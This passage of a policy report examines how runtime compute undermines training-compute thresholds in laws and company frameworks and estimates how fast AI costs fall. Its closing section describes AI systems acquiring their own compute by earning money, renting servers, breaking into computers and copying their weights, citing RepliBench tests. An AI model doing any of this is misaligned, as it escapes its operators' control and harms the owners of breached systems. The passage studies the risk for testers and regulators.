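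Other companies have also put cost or speed into their thresholds for automated research. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one sign of the most serious level of self-improvement was a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the wall-clock time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

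These conditions help with forecasting economic effects, but a tester can't use them to decide how long to let a model work on a dangerous task. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results across runtime budgets, which would make that choice visible. They also want testers to state the rules of the test and compare generations of models at matched budgets, especially where the results affect safety or policy. Budgets are currently hard to compare because some published tests limit tokens while others limit turns or clock time, and the researchers had to estimate the equivalent in tokens themselves. They deliberately kept their methods simple, so their curves show the least that a determined user could get from these models.

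With a published curve, a company could set a threshold in dollars. For instance, it could require stronger safeguards if anyone can get a given harmful task done for less than $100,000 of runtime compute. Cheaper chips or better scaffolds would then be reasons to reassess an old model. To choose the dollar figure, the company would still have to judge which attackers to worry about.

### Laws that count training compute

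Several laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, along with a test of the company's revenue. A US executive order, since rescinded, also used 10²⁶. A compute threshold is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, and it exempts the great majority of developers.

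Ord argues that runtime compute weakens the two legal thresholds for training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, uses 10,000 times more runtime compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷, which is above both.

Ord relies on Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, under which this is possible but not certain. By that rule, 10,000 times as much runtime compute is equivalent to between 100 and 10,000 times as much training compute, and Ord's example requires 1,000. This equivalence would also have to hold across four orders of magnitude of runtime compute, although gains often level off sooner. The danger is greatest where someone has a few important tasks and can devote an enormous compute budget to each.

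He doesn't conclude that governments should drop the thresholds, because models with a lot of training can use extra runtime compute too, and the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of both. He suggests several repairs:

- Regulators could set a lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them for long reasoning, for example 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁶, at the price of a more complicated rule.
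- They could rely more on tests of what models can do with large runtime budgets. According to Ord, the EU's law permits this but SB 53 doesn't.
- They could require companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them.

The code of practice that accompanies the EU law already requires developers to take runtime compute into account. But Ord notes that the law's training threshold requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market. A company could run an unreleased model internally, with as much runtime compute as it liked, without triggering that oversight.

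Better training methods also weaken the thresholds. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute had become an inadequate indicator of capability. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. backslashN worries about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller clusters may now be enough to train such models. A commenter replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since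 the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could by itself miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

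The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and give the best-funded companies an advantage. He argued that it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Anthropic's disclosure weakens this comparison, because some frontier models evidently used less than a tenth of that 10²⁷ figure. The threshold could still be costly for a small company just above it, although the restriction to large developers partly addresses that concern.

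Kaplan's disclosure and Ord's argument are independent. Extra runtime compute could let a model below a threshold perform as well as one above it, even if every model were trained with the same methods. Better methods would also keep producing stronger models from the same amount of training if runtime budgets never rose.

A newer proposal has the same gap. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone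 would also leave runtime compute unrestricted. Anthropic would combine several measurements, including tests of the finished model's capabilities and of its ability to evade monitoring.

### Would high running costs soften the arrival of human-level AI?

Ord also sees an advantage in AI that needs a lot of runtime compute. If developers reach human-level AI mostly by training larger models, the chips from the training run can immediately run a vast number of copies. If they reach it by using 100 times as much runtime compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed, so the new system could take on only 1% as many tasks on its first day.

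The system might also cost more than the people it could replace. If so, companies couldn't make a profit from running it and use that money to buy chips for more copies. Ord suggests that policymakers could see demonstrations of the system, and safety researchers could study it, before it transformed the economy.

How long this would last depends on how fast costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that they fall fourfold each year. They multiply a 1.5-fold improvement in hardware by a roughly threefold improvement in running efficiency, then round down from 4.5. At that rate, a billion-dollar workload would cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. The prices customers pay for a given benchmark score have fallen faster, by 5 to 10 times a year in one estimate they cite and 13 times in another, though competition between providers explains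 some of that.

If a task costs *C* now, the time until it costs only *B* is

$$t = \frac{\log(C/B)}{\log f}$$

years, where *f* is the factor by which costs fall each year. Suppose the first AI that can replace a software engineer costs $12,000 an hour, 100 times the $120 that Ord uses for a human one.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the AI costs $120 an hour | A $1 billion workload after six years |
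|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | $244,000 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | $64,000 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | $1,000 |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | $200 |

So Ord's softer arrival would probably last a few years, even with a hundredfold difference in cost. That is useful time for testing and passing laws, but a government that relied on the high price would have to act before it fell. By the same formula, if a test finds that a model can do a harmful task for $1 million, a group with $10,000 would have to wait about two to three years before it could afford the task.

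Costs may fall more slowly than estimated because more advanced systems need more compute and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, companies may use new chips for research rather than for serving models. They also expect attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to use AI more as costs fall, so a defender may not save anything. But high costs don't slow every use equally. A company might be willing to pay 100 times a researcher's salary for AI that improves its next model or makes the current one cheaper to run, which could shorten the expensive period for everyone else.

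### Systems that obtain their own compute

All of these limits depend on a person or company supplying the compute. Some AI systems might get more for themselves by earning money, renting servers or breaking into other people's computers.

Suppose a system gets back *g* dollars for every dollar it spends on compute, is paid once a month and spends everything on more compute. Its budget after *t* months is

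$$B_t = B_0\,g^{\,t}$$

Suppose a system starts with $1,000 and reinvests everything it earns each month. If it earns $1.50 for each dollar it spends, it has about $130,000 a month to spend after a year. If it earns 95 cents, it has $540. Two such systems might score similarly on a benchmark, but only the first can pay for its own growth. It couldn't grow at this rate for long, because customers run out and competition lowers the price of the work. Falling chip prices have the opposite effect, since each dollar buys more work.

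A system could steal compute even if *g* is 1 or less, as long as it is skilled enough at breaking into other systems, and models get better at that with larger compute budgets. It could then use the stolen compute to look for more.

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tested parts of an AI system's ability to replicate itself, which it divided into obtaining money and compute, copying weights out of a company's systems, getting the copies to run and keeping them running. The best models of early 2025 could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security. They had more trouble with providers' identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. These results are more than a year and a half old, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now. A model that passes each part separately might also fail at the whole sequence in the real world, where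 companies can freeze accounts and shut down servers.

An operator doesn't fully control the compute budget of a system with these skills, because the system may be able to use the compute it has to get more. Testers should therefore estimate how much compute it could obtain from its starting budget, an idea close to what Apollo Research calls reachable capabilities, and test it at that level too. An operator's token limit restricts such a system only while it can't access its own weights or another account that can run them.
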